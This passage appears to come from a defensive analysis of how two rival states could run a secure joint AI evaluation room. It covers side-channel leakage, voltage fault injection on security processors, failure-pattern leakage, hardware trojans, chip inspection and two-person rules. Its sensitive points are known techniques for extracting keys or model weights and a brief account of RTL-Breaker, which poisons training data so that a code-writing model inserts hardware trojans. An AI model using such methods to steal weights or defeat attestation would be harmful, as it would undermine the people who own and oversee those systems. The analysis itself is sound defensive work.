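| Vibration picked up by optical fibre | Around 1 Mbit/s or more (estimate) | 3 months or less | Inspection, and control of every fibre |
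| Magnetic field through a metal cage | 40 bit/s at 1.5 m | 6,000 years | None in the survey |

The fastest rates come from laboratory set-ups with purpose-built devices at both ends, often on clean, flat surfaces. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding such devices, because an AI server has no legitimate need for an ultrasonic transmitter. But malicious software alone can make ordinary memory chips transmit radio signals, and inspectors would find nothing suspicious in the chips. A standard metal computer case cut the range of these signals to about three metres, compared with more than eight for a case with a glass panel.

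### How far below the noise a signal must be

No receiver can pick up an unlimited amount of information from a weak signal. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz (not state B), *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. A defender can lower *C* by weakening the signal, adding noise or narrowing the band.

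Suppose the defender wants to allow at most 1 kbit/s across a band 1 GHz wide. Then *C*/*B* is one millionth, and

*S*/*N* = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The signal has to be about 62 dB below the noise. If a hidden transmitter's signal would otherwise reach the listener at 40 dB above the noise, the defences have to weaken it by 102 dB in total. In open air, a listener ten times as far away receives a signal 20 dB weaker.

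### Shields, filters, noise and physical breaks

In theory, a metal wall is more than enough to block radio signals. By MIRI's figures, a steel sheet one millimetre thick should weaken an 800 MHz signal by more than 1,200 dB. The leaks come through the doors, cables and air vents. The survey cites tests in which enclosures built to an NSA specification, NSA 94-106, weakened signals by about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. But an AI rack needs strong airflow, thick power cables and many fibres, which make that standard hard to meet. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper enclosure with at least two right-angled bends in every duct, and relies on noise and sensors to compensate for the weaker shielding.

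Power cables need filters that let the mains current through and block faster signals. Commercial filters usually leave a gap in the kilohertz range. If that gap is 10 kHz wide and a hidden signal is as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10 kbit/s, and the 64 such cables in the survey's eight-rack unit can together carry 640 kbit/s. MIRI estimates that added noise could reduce each cable's rate to tens of bits per second.

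For a very short test, the site could avoid the problem by running the rack from batteries inside the room. At 1,200 watts each, 72 GPUs use about 86 kilowatt-hours in an hour, roughly what a large electric car stores. A week-long test would need over 14 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, so batteries are poorly suited to long tests.

Anyone who knows exactly what noise a generator is producing can subtract it, so it matters who controls the generator. MIRI uses this for defence by having B run both the noise generator and the sensor in A's data centre, so that the sensor can cancel the noise and pick up the signals beneath it. Ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of known noise this way. But in an evaluation room, B may be the one trying to steal the weights, and a generator under B's control would give A little protection from B. Each state should therefore run its own generator, so that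 neither can subtract all the noise.

A shield weakens noise generated inside it as much as it weakens the leaking signal, so using both defences gives less protection against a listener outside than their separate effects would suggest. At least one noise generator should therefore stand between the inner shield and the outer wall, where the inner shield does not weaken its noise.

Other paths need a physical break. A gap between two racks stops vibration from passing directly between them, and soft mountings keep it out of the floor. Cooling water can fall through air into a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and electrical signals in the water. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel. The site can convert the light in a fibre into an electrical signal and back, as in Cankaya's sealed room.

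Sensors then check whether any signals are still getting out. They should also look for signals coming in, because an attacker can aim radio waves at a machine and study what comes back. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this technique on household electronics in *Injected and Leaked*. They found signals that passive listening had missed and recovered intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 metres away.

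A shield does not necessarily prevent this. Awal and Rahman (2026), in *ShieldBypass*, covered a small processor with three types of shielding in turn. Passive listening no longer revealed which program the processor was running, but active probing from just outside the shield still did. They tested only three very different programs, one of which did nothing, so the result is weak evidence that anyone could extract weights from a shielded GPU. It is much stronger evidence that a shield can pass an ordinary emissions test and still leak under active probing.

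Active attacks, such as probing, often leave detectable traces, whereas passive listening is hard to notice (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2026). A guard would also probably question anyone holding an antenna against the enclosure.

MIRI estimates that parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price at $4 million each. This excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time. The price of power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand. The design is based on three weeks of research without a prototype, and MIRI expects that states would want to build one and attack it before trusting the design.

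### A safe limit for a data centre but not for an evaluation room

MIRI's limit of a few kilobits a second makes sense in a data centre where B is checking for secret work. At 5 kbit/s, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about three and a half years, which would give B time to discover the leak. A would also struggle to run a useful secret project over such a slow channel.

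At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second. Even the 40 bit/s magnetic channel, which MIRI does not defend against because it is so slow, could leak a key in just over six seconds. Cankaya concedes that the tolerance does not apply in the evaluation room, where he would accept almost no leakage to B.

If the two states want at most one bit to escape during a week-long test, the formula requires any signal across the same 1 GHz band to stay about 149 dB below the noise, which is 600 million times weaker than the data-centre target. At 100 dB below the noise, the theoretical limit is still 0.14 bits a second, enough to leak a key in half an hour. A real transmitter would probably fall far short of that limit, but A cannot easily prove how far short.

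But the states can make a small leak less useful. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted file, so A could carry the file to a neutral site on a drive under its own guard instead of sending it over a network. In Cankaya's sealed room, there is no encrypted copy outside A's building, so B would have to leak the weights themselves. At 5 kbit/s, leaking a trillion weights would take about 50 years.

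This does not protect B's questions, which A could read as soon as they leaked. A also has small secrets, such as a page of notes on how it trained the model, which would leak in about five seconds at the same rate. An evaluation room therefore needs much stronger protection than MIRI proposes for a data centre, even if the weights and their key are never together outside the room.

Cankaya rejects TEMPEST-grade construction for whole data centres because it is expensive and slow to produce, but these objections are weak for a small room with three racks. If the shielding cost $5 million, it would add about 40% to the price of the racks, which is very little compared with the value of a model worth billions.

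Secret specifications are a bigger obstacle, because a Chinese inspector has no reason to trust a filter on the basis of an American test he is not allowed to read. The two states would do better to agree on a public test, in which they put a transmitter inside the finished room and measure what gets out with the doors, cables and cooling as they will be during the evaluation. They should also probe the room actively. Each state would need to bring its own receivers, because a state that planned to listen would have reason to under-report what it picked up.

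## Can whoever supplies power, cooling and repairs induce faults?

The cables and pipes that can carry signals out of an evaluation room also bring in electricity and cooling water. The site operator controls both supplies and usually sends the technicians. If B has bribed someone on the operator's staff, B may be able to disturb the machine while its own guards stand beside A's and do nothing wrong.

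### How a disturbance becomes an error

A processor works in steps set by a clock. Between ticks, signals travel through chains of transistors, and at the next tick the chip stores whatever values have arrived. A drop in voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, so a signal may arrive too late, causing the chip to store a wrong value. A faster clock has the same effect because it leaves signals less time. Heat can also disrupt the timing, and an electromagnetic pulse creates stray currents in one part of the chip. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) also lists lasers and ion beams, which can hit precise spots on a chip but are more invasive.

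Many such errors crash the machine, but the attacker wants one that makes the chip skip a particular instruction. Suppose a program checks a signature, and the next instruction stops the machine if the signature is invalid. If the chip skips that instruction, it will run forged software.

### Attacks on security processors

AMD's server chips contain a small separate processor that manages the memory encryption keys and signs attestations. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) briefly lowered this processor's voltage while it checked AMD's public key at start-up. Most attempts failed, but occasionally the processor accepted the researchers' key instead and ran their firmware. This let them decrypt protected memory and extract the keys that sign attestations.

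The attack used about $42 of equipment and worked on all three generations of AMD server chips that then supported memory encryption for virtual machines. At the best settings, between 0.13% and 0.2% of attempts succeeded, and the machine could restart about 1,100 times an hour. AMD replied that the finding had little practical importance because the attack required physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Buhren answered that any AMD server chip would work, not only the victim's. An attacker targeting A and B would need one of the processors on their approved list.

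*faulTPM* (2023) extended the method, using voltage faults to extract a permanent secret from AMD processors with a built-in TPM, the kind of security chip some operators use to vouch for their machines. An AMD bulletin reproduced in Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* reports voltage faults against a desktop chip from the newer Zen 4 generation. It does not establish whether Zen 4 server chips have the same weakness.

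Good design makes these attacks slower. Microsoft built random delays into the start-up of its Xbox One console to make faults harder to time, and nobody broke it for about 12 years. The attack that did needed two faults in the same start-up, each with about a 1% chance of success, so only about one attempt in 10,000 worked, and finding the right settings took millions of restarts (Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*). A million restarts would take about five weeks at three seconds each, the time a restart took on AMD's servers. But Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, because it is in the silicon (Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026)).

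Built-in detectors also help, but they don't stop every attack. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes a laser attack on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that has detectors for voltage and clock disturbances. The attack required destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. A state could easily afford the equipment, but could hardly use it on a rack with a rival's guard in the room.

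None of these projects attacked a data-centre GPU, where most of A's model would run. The security processor is still an attractive target because a successful attack on it can expose the keys that protect everything else.

### From the building supply to the chip

All these attacks acted at the circuit board or on the chip. The operator's feeder, the cable that brings power into the building, is much further from the chip.

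The common double-conversion type of uninterruptible power supply converts incoming alternating current to direct current, uses some of it to charge a battery, and generates new alternating current. The rack's power supplies convert this to direct current and typically store enough energy to keep running through an interruption of about 10 milliseconds. Regulators beside the processor then reduce the voltage to around one volt and continually correct it. Capacitors around the chip smooth out the fastest changes.

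Each stage weakens fast disturbances more than slow ones. For a simple filter, the fraction that gets through is roughly

*f*₀ / *f*

where *f* is the frequency of the disturbance and *f*₀ is the frequency above which the filter starts to work. If *f*₀ is 100 Hz, a disturbance lasting about a microsecond, or roughly 1 MHz, emerges at a ten-thousandth of its original strength. A second such filter would cut it to a hundred-millionth. Real equipment is less tidy, since fast interference can jump between neighbouring wires, so A and B should measure what reaches the board in the finished room.

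Timing is an even bigger obstacle. In the 2021 attack, the voltage drop had to fall within a window of roughly 50 to 250 nanoseconds. One cycle of 50 Hz mains power lasts 20 milliseconds, at least 80,000 times as long. An operator at the feeder cannot see when the processor reaches the right instruction, and could not deliver a clean pulse to the processor anyway.

Slow disturbances do get through. A long power cut stops the machine once the batteries run out, and a failed pump heats the chips over seconds or minutes until they slow down or switch off. Heat can make errors more common, but the operator cannot use it to choose which instruction fails. The realistic threat from the feeder is therefore delay or damage. AMD does not claim that its design prevents this, and Asad and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee availability against an adversary who controls the power switch.

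A network cable can give the operator much more direct control over the chip's voltage than a power cable can. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. Chen and Oswald (2023) found in *PMFault* that flaws in this controller on a widely used Supermicro board let an attacker command the processor's voltage regulator. The attacker needed administrator rights on the server but no physical access. Lowering the voltage caused errors inside Intel's SGX, and raising it to 2.84 volts, nearly twice the processor's permitted maximum, destroyed the chip.

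Intel's attestation could not reveal the attack, because it does not cover the controller's firmware. Supermicro said its next generation of boards resisted the attack by filtering commands to the regulator and checking the controller's firmware. A and B should choose such a board and still leave the management port unconnected. The older board also had two jumpers, small removable connectors, that could disconnect the regulator from the controller.

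### The technician's visit

A technician works directly on the machine, with tools and spare parts, and so bypasses the equipment between the power feeder and the chip. Buhren and colleagues list maintenance staff among those who could carry out their attack. Their device was small enough to fit inside an ordinary server case, and with minor changes it could have worked without an external computer. They prepared one server in under four hours. Afterwards, the server's attestations would still have passed the customer's checks, even though it was running altered firmware.

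Attackers don't need much information about the target either. *GlitchLab* (2026) automates the search for effective voltage faults on small devices. It requires access to the board and its power supply, but no source code or earlier map of the chip's weak points. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a small device that makes a processor keep reading old data from memory. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs only brief access to the machine to insert the device.

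Repairs are frequent enough to provide such an opening. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a room with three 72-GPU racks would have an interruption about every nine days, though some would need only a restart. B could tamper with a spare part and let an honest technician install it.

### Keeping the operator at the wall

A and B can limit the operator's role to delivering power and water to the outside of the room. The last uninterruptible power supply, the filters and the rack's power supplies would then be inside the room, under the same joint custody as the computers. The shielding that keeps radio signals in would also weaken electromagnetic pulses from outside.

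Each state should keep its own log of voltage, temperature, restarts and door openings, so that neither the operator nor the other state can falsify the only record. Detailed power readings could reveal something about the model's computations, so the instruments should store only readings outside agreed limits.

A separate circuit could cut the power and wipe the keys if a reading went too far outside those limits. For faults too fast for such a circuit, Buhren and colleagues see promise in an Nvidia patent in which parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage. They warn, however, that some voltage drops might cause errors without setting off the alarm. Knechtel and colleagues describe voltage regulators built into the layer that connects several chips in one package. This would leave fewer exposed wires to tamper with, but an electromagnetic pulse could still reach the chip.

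A limit on restarts would be simpler and probably more effective. If each attempt at the 2021 attack has an independent 0.13% to 0.2% chance of success, an hour of unlimited restarts gives the attacker a 76% to 89% chance. If the machine stays off after three failed starts until both states agree to restart it, the chance is at most 0.6%. The device that counts failed starts must be outside the server, where altered firmware cannot reset it. A state could still improve its odds by practising on a copy, so the limit should be as low as normal operation allows.

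Technicians should only replace faulty servers, never open them in the room. A mixed escort team would watch a technician remove the whole server and install a sealed spare, chosen at random from a jointly held stock. The old server would remain in joint custody. This is wasteful, since a failed fan could put a whole server out of use, but it denies an attacker the hours of private access they need.

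### Malice, defect or cosmic ray

These precautions will not prevent every failure. Suppose the three clusters in Cankaya's sealed room give different answers to one of B's questions. Somebody may have induced a fault, a memory chip may be wearing out, or a particle produced by a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. If the states repeat the run and the error disappears, they can largely rule out a permanent defect, but they still can't tell whether the error came from a cosmic ray or from an attacker who chose not to induce the fault again.

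Cankaya leaves open how an investigation should reach its finding of error or malice. A and B might use a ladder like this:

1. The room repeats the run automatically and tells nobody outside.
2. If the failure recurs, the two states compare their logs of power, temperature, restarts and visits.
3. They replace the suspect unit and repeat the run.
4. Experts from both states test the old unit inside the room with harmless data.
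5. If they still disagree, a third party examines the evidence, and the states repeat the whole evaluation on different hardware.

Each step needs a deadline, or one state could stall the evaluation by asking for more tests. Cankaya's demand for a definite finding is also too strict for a single event, because a cosmic ray may leave no trace. The ladder therefore needs a third outcome, "unexplained", with a limit on how often it can occur.

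The fault budget is an agreed rate of failures above which the states investigate. The right level depends on how often runs fail when nobody is attacking the room. Suppose 1,000 runs normally produce three random failures on average. A budget of 10 would then almost never raise a false alarm, because the chance of more than 10 random failures is about 0.03%. If the normal average is five, that chance rises to 1.4%. But a generous budget also lets an attacker cause some failures without triggering an investigation.

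### How much a failure can reveal

B's cluster, which holds A's weights during the evaluation, can deliberately spoil a run by disagreeing with the other clusters. If B's officials outside can see which runs failed, the cluster may be able to send them information through the pattern of failures.

Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault, which suggests that 10 failures could leak 10 bits. The true limit is much higher if the attacker can choose which runs fail. A single failure among 1,000 runs can point to any number from 1 to 1,000, which is already about 10 bits. For 10 failures, the number of possible patterns is

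1000! / (10! × 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³

and log₂ of that number is about 78 bits. This is enough for only about ten characters of text, but four such evaluations could leak a 256-bit encryption key. A and B should therefore use a new key for each evaluation, so that the pieces never add up to a whole one.

They can also hide the pattern of failures by having the room shuffle the results and hold them until a batch is complete, so that outsiders learn only how many runs in the batch failed. Both measures are necessary, because shuffling does nothing if outsiders can see each failure as it happens. The table shows the most that a rigged machine could leak if up to 10 failures are allowed in 1,000 runs.

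| What people outside learn | Possible messages | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs failed | About 2.7 × 10²³ | 78 bits |
| The number of failures in each shuffled batch of 100 | 184,756 | 17.5 bits |
| Only the total, at the end | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Only whether the total was within budget | 2 | 1 bit |

The cheating machine must not control the shuffling, since it could encode a message in the new order. Releasing only a total avoids this problem because there is no list to arrange. If the questions are also run in a secret random order, an operator who wants to spoil a particular answer won't know when to cut the power.

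Repeated runs could still reveal the failures by making the evaluation last longer. To prevent this, every evaluation could use the same number of time slots, say 1,020, with dummy runs filling the unused ones. A failure that requires a technician is harder to hide, because the guards will see the visit and can report its time to their governments. Spare servers already running in the room would let the states postpone most repairs until the evaluation ends.

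## Can both states trust where the hardware came from?

Sealed spares and mixed escort teams protect a server only from the day both states take custody of it, so they do not protect against earlier tampering. A and B therefore need to know who could have tampered with the server at each step, from chip design to rack installation.

### From the design file to the evaluation room

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a circuit. An attacker can insert one as early as the design stage, where chip companies increasingly use AI models to write the code that describes a circuit. Knechtel and colleagues review an attack called RTL-Breaker, in which someone plants examples in public code used to train such a model. The model then adds a trojan whenever a rare keyword appears in a request, and the circuit can still pass standard checks.

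The company sends its finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one foundry employee with access to the files could change the layout alone. A hacker who intercepted the file could do the same.

A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. If the package includes a malicious chip from another supplier, that chip might spy on the data passing through. An X-ray should reveal an extra chip, but it might not reveal altered wiring. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a scan of Nvidia's P100, a GPU from 2016, in which the interposer's finest wiring is too blurred to inspect.

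The table lists who could interfere at each step and what A and B could ask for to detect it.

| Step | Who could alter the hardware | Record or seal that might show it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An employee, an outside supplier of circuits, or whoever controls the design software | Signed copies of every version | A trojan that looks like an honest mistake |
| Fabrication | A foundry employee, or someone who intercepts the layout | Hash of the layout, and images of sample chips | Changes too small for the images |
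| Packaging | The packaging plant, or the supplier of another chip | Serial numbers, and X-rays of the package | Changes to the finest wiring |
| Server assembly | Factory staff, or a parts supplier | Parts list, firmware hashes, and X-rays of each board | A trojan inside a genuine-looking part |
| Shipping | Customs officers, carriers or warehouse staff | Seals and couriers from both states | Anything done before sealing |
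| Installation | Technicians or guards | Video, and a joint log of every part | Anything already inside |

### The Moscow typewriters

Shipping is the step with the best-documented failure. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official NSA history, describes how the Soviet Union bugged typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. In 1984 the NSA replaced about ten tons of the embassy's equipment and took the old machines back to the US to examine. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil in an IBM typewriter and X-rayed the whole machine. A metal bar inside contained a device that sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text to a listening post by radio.

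American inspectors found 16 of these bugs in Moscow and at the consulate in Leningrad. The first had arrived in 1976. Soviet intelligence most likely installed them while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and a skilled technician would have needed only about half an hour for each.

An inspector had X-rayed typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and found nothing. He X-rayed only the power components because he expected any bug to change them, but the bugs of that time ran on batteries. The FBI later tried to work out when each machine had arrived and who had used it, but failed, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. A and B should keep their own records for as long as the site exists.

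The NSA took much more care with the replacements. Staff X-rayed and took apart every item before shipping to have a reference for later inspections. They used plastic bags that they believed the Soviet Union could not copy, and put microscopic marks on the seals and staples. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door. Couriers went with the shipment, American personnel guarded it at a warehouse in Germany, and alarms protected the equipment that stayed overnight in the embassy's attic.

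Maneki reports that, as far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because American inspectors had also believed for years that the old typewriters were not bugged.

Shipping is harder for A and B because each has to guard against the other as well as outsiders. The United States could choose its seals in secret and put the crates under diplomatic protection. If A did that, B would not know what was in the crates. From the factory gate onward, each state would therefore need its own seals, its own courier and its own copy of the sensor records.

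### The bugged embassy building

The evaluation room also has a supply chain. In 1979 the United States began building new embassy offices in Moscow. The State Department let a Soviet state company prefabricate large parts of the building elsewhere without supervision, according to the podcast Malicious Life, which draws on a history of American codebreaking by Thomas Johnson. Between 600 and 800 Soviet workers put up the building, and only 20 to 30 Americans oversaw them. The building was full of listening devices, and the US government eventually rejected it.

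The United States later removed the top two floors and built four new ones, using American workers with security clearances and materials shipped from home. A and B could not both insist on using only their own workers. The host's builders could put up an ordinary hall, and A and B could then assemble the shielded evaluation room inside it as a separate metal box. Both states would watch the panels, filters and doors being made, since these are far easier to inspect than a whole building. A microphone in the outer concrete might still pick up a leaking signal, so they would have to test the shielding after the hall was finished.

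### Why a leading-edge chip is so hard to check

Inspectors can X-ray a circuit board and compare it with a reference, much as the NSA did with the typewriters. Chips are far harder to check, because a trojan might change only a few of their transistors. Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so one of 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, has around 80 billion.

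Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. Some cells with opposite functions look the same under an electron microscope, such as one that passes a signal on unchanged and one that turns every 1 into a 0. Dorschel and colleagues studied four cell libraries and found five pairs of cells in the newest, a 28-nanometre library, that their method could not tell apart.

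They then took the layout of an open-source processor and swapped two cells in the circuit that decides whether a program may use protected memory. The circuit then approved every request, so any program on such a processor could read the keys that protect A's weights. They tested the change only in simulation. The trojan is also crude, because anyone who tried a forbidden request would see it succeed. A trojan that waits for a secret trigger would need more cells.

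Chip designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little downside. This would help with a new chip for the site, but not with existing GPUs.

Doping trojans, which alter only the trace elements in the silicon, do not even require a different cell. They can make a transistor stay on or off permanently, which could, for example, make the random numbers behind an encryption key predictable. Special electron-microscope methods can reveal changes that ordinary ones miss, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them well across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

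Inspectors usually examine a chip's transistors by grinding or etching the chip away layer by layer and photographing each layer. This destroys the chip, and a clean result doesn't prove that the next chip from the same wafer is identical. Electrical tests can't prove this either, because clean chips differ slightly from one another, and a small trojan may change the readings by less than this normal variation.

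Public research on inspecting chips also lags far behind chip manufacturing. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuit designs from hardware. Only four examined chips with the kind of transistor introduced around 2012, and none examined the newest kind. The survey concludes that nobody can properly verify current generations of chips. Government laboratories may be further ahead, but a state is unlikely to accept results its rival obtained by secret methods.

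### What the new X-ray images can show

X-ray imaging of chips has become much better since 2024. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a three-dimensional image of part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, compared with 15 in 2017. The method, ptychography, moves the sample through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps, and a computer combines the scattering patterns into one image. Yahyaei and colleagues recommend that features be two to three times the size of the resolution, so a 4-nanometre image should be good enough to inspect details of about 8 to 12 nanometres.

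The method doesn't require slicing the sample layer by layer, but the researchers first had to cut the sample out of the chip. It was less than 5 micrometres wide, and collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). An 800-square-millimetre chip contains more than 40 million pieces of that size, so one machine would need about 186,000 years to image them all. An upgrade to the Swiss X-ray source could in theory cut the time per piece to an hour, but the whole chip would still take about 4,600 years.

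The same institute has imaged an older generation of chip without cutting out a sample, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Both results needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, used a machine that fits in an ordinary laboratory. It reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres on a thinned chip from a much older generation, and took ten hours to image a region far smaller than a grain of sand.

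A chip can now be imaged without being destroyed, but no one can image a whole leading-edge chip in a useful time. Inspectors could still examine a few important regions, such as the circuit that checks signatures, in a handful of sample chips. They would probably miss altered doping, because the added elements make up at most a few atoms in a thousand.

Each state could X-ray the chips at its own synchrotron. Argyriou (2026), in *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads*, reports that China's new synchrotron is operating and can compete directly with the upgraded American one. He considers the value of such images for checking chips made overseas self-evident. Inspectors also need something to compare the image with. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024) suggests the original design, but the design of an Nvidia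 GPU is one of the company's most valuable secrets. Without it, China could only compare the chips with each other, which would not reveal a trojan present in all of them.

### How many to take apart

Suppose a fraction *p* of the chips in a large batch contain a trojan, and inspectors take apart *n* of them at random. If they always recognise a trojan when they see one, the chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as for repeated acts of cheating:

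*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are bad, the inspectors need to take apart 299 to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, with 72 GPUs in each, that would destroy about $17 million worth of hardware.

Sampling works badly when an attacker alters only one item. If one rack in a batch of 100 contains a trojan, taking apart 10 gives a 10% chance of finding it. The formula gives 9.6% because it assumes a batch so large that removing a few items makes no difference. To be 95% sure of finding the trojan, the inspectors would have to destroy 95 racks.

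The inspectors also have to recognise the trojan. If they would notice it only half the time, they need 598 chips instead of 299. If they cannot recognise it at all, no number of chips is enough. Six of the 44 typewriters that the NSA took home contained bugs, so a thorough search of ten chosen at random would have had about an 81% chance of finding one. The inspector in 1978 looked in the wrong place, so examining more machines in the same way would not have helped.

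### One set to use and others to dismantle

An evaluation room needs only a few racks, so A and B can use a better method. The supplier delivers several identical sets of hardware. A and B put them all under joint custody, choose one set at random to use, and take the others apart.

If there are five sets and an attacker has altered one, the states will choose that one only 20% of the time. Otherwise it is dismantled, and the inspectors may find the trojan. Altering more sets is worse for the attacker, because at least one altered set is then certain to be dismantled. With *k* sets and inspectors who recognise every trojan, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1/*k*.

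The four extra sets, at three racks each, would cost $48 million. Even two sets might be enough to deter an attack. They give a one-half chance of detection, and in the earlier example any chance above a third deterred B from stealing the weights.

The details of the draw matter:

- It has to take place after delivery, so that the supplier cannot know which set the states will use.
- Neither state may control the result. They can combine two secret numbers, as in the network gateway.
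- Spare parts must come from the same pool, or an attacker could alter only the spares.
- Both states should take the sets apart together. A state working alone could plant a trojan and then accuse the other of putting it there.

Drawing lots defeats a customs officer, bribed factory worker or other attacker who alters particular machines. It doesn't help against a trojan in the chip's design, because every set will contain it. Putting a trojan in every chip is riskier for the attacker, since any customer might find it. But the Soviet bugs show that a well-hidden device can go unnoticed for years.

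### Whose chips could both states accept?

The leading AI chips are American designs that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes largely in Taiwan. Under Cankaya's rule that a state should trust only domestically made processors, the United States could not trust most Nvidia GPUs either. The United States is still in a much stronger position than China, because it can ask Nvidia for the design and question the engineers.

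In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

The hardware China could accept probably depends on whose model it runs. If an American model is being tested, a trojan in an Nvidia GPU could expose China's questions or forge the score, but it would not put China's own models at risk. In that case, China might accept GPUs chosen at random from stock that a company in a third country bought before anyone proposed the test. It could also recheck a sample of the answers on its own processors, using the redundant hardware in Cankaya's sealed room.

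If China is the tested state, its weights would be inside the American GPU. An air gap and good shielding would make them hard to extract, but China would still have good reason to insist on a Chinese chip such as Huawei's Ascend. The United States would then worry about the secrecy of its questions and the accuracy of the score. It would also find it harder to select chips at random, because companies sell them mostly inside China, where the government could influence the stock.

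The most promising rule is for each state's model to run on that state's own chips while the other state rechecks the answers. This keeps each state's weights off its rival's processors, except for whatever the rival needs for rechecking. But the rule relies on exact recomputation, which Cankaya has so far tested only for Nvidia GPUs.

The two states might be able to agree on simpler chips. Knechtel and colleagues describe interposers with their own circuits, which check every message between the other chips in a package and slow the system by about 4% on average. A factory can make these interposers with older technology, whose larger features are easier to inspect, and A and B could publish the whole design. The states would still need a factory that both could watch. The record in nuclear arms control is discouraging. According to Cankaya, researchers in that field have tried for three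 decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

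## Do two-person rules work when the two people serve rival states?

Taking racks apart, swapping servers and checking seals all require people from both states in the same room. Armed forces and organisations that hold important cryptographic keys already have rules that make people watch each other, known as two-person integrity or dual control. They wrote these rules for people on the same side, so states A and B would have to change them.

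### What the existing rules require

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets up no-lone zones around nuclear weapons, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and have a duty to stop it. A breach occurs as soon as a lone person has a chance to tamper, even if they do nothing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the same test of competence to all the services.

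The military protects its most secret encryption keys much the same way. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020), people in a no-lone zone must stay in sight of each other. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, also requires two combination locks on each container and forbids anyone to hold both combinations.

One of the most openly documented examples of shared control protects the internet's root zone, the top level of its address system. A master key signs the keys that sign the root zone, so that computers can check that an address record is genuine. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet body ICANN, keeps the master key in a tamper-resistant device inside a safe. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" from outside organisations to be involved whenever the key is used. Their smartcards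 all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on controlling who can reach the cards.

The cards are in a second safe. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) assigns the combinations of the two safes to different people, and PTI changes a combination whenever someone who holds it leaves. Staff follow a written script at each ceremony, and a witness confirms that they did.

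### What changes when the other guard is an opponent

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. It aims for a chance below one in a million that enough of them could collude to use the key, and the 2025 edition keeps both figures. The arithmetic works out. Four of the jobs have two holders each, either of whom can do the job, so the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. The chance of a complete dishonest team is therefore

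0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034

or about one in three million.

If A and B adopted this scheme and split the positions, each would supply one of the two people for every job and at least three of the seven officers. B's people could then open both safes and use the key with nobody from A present. The one-in-three-million figure would not apply, because B's seven people would all be following the same orders.

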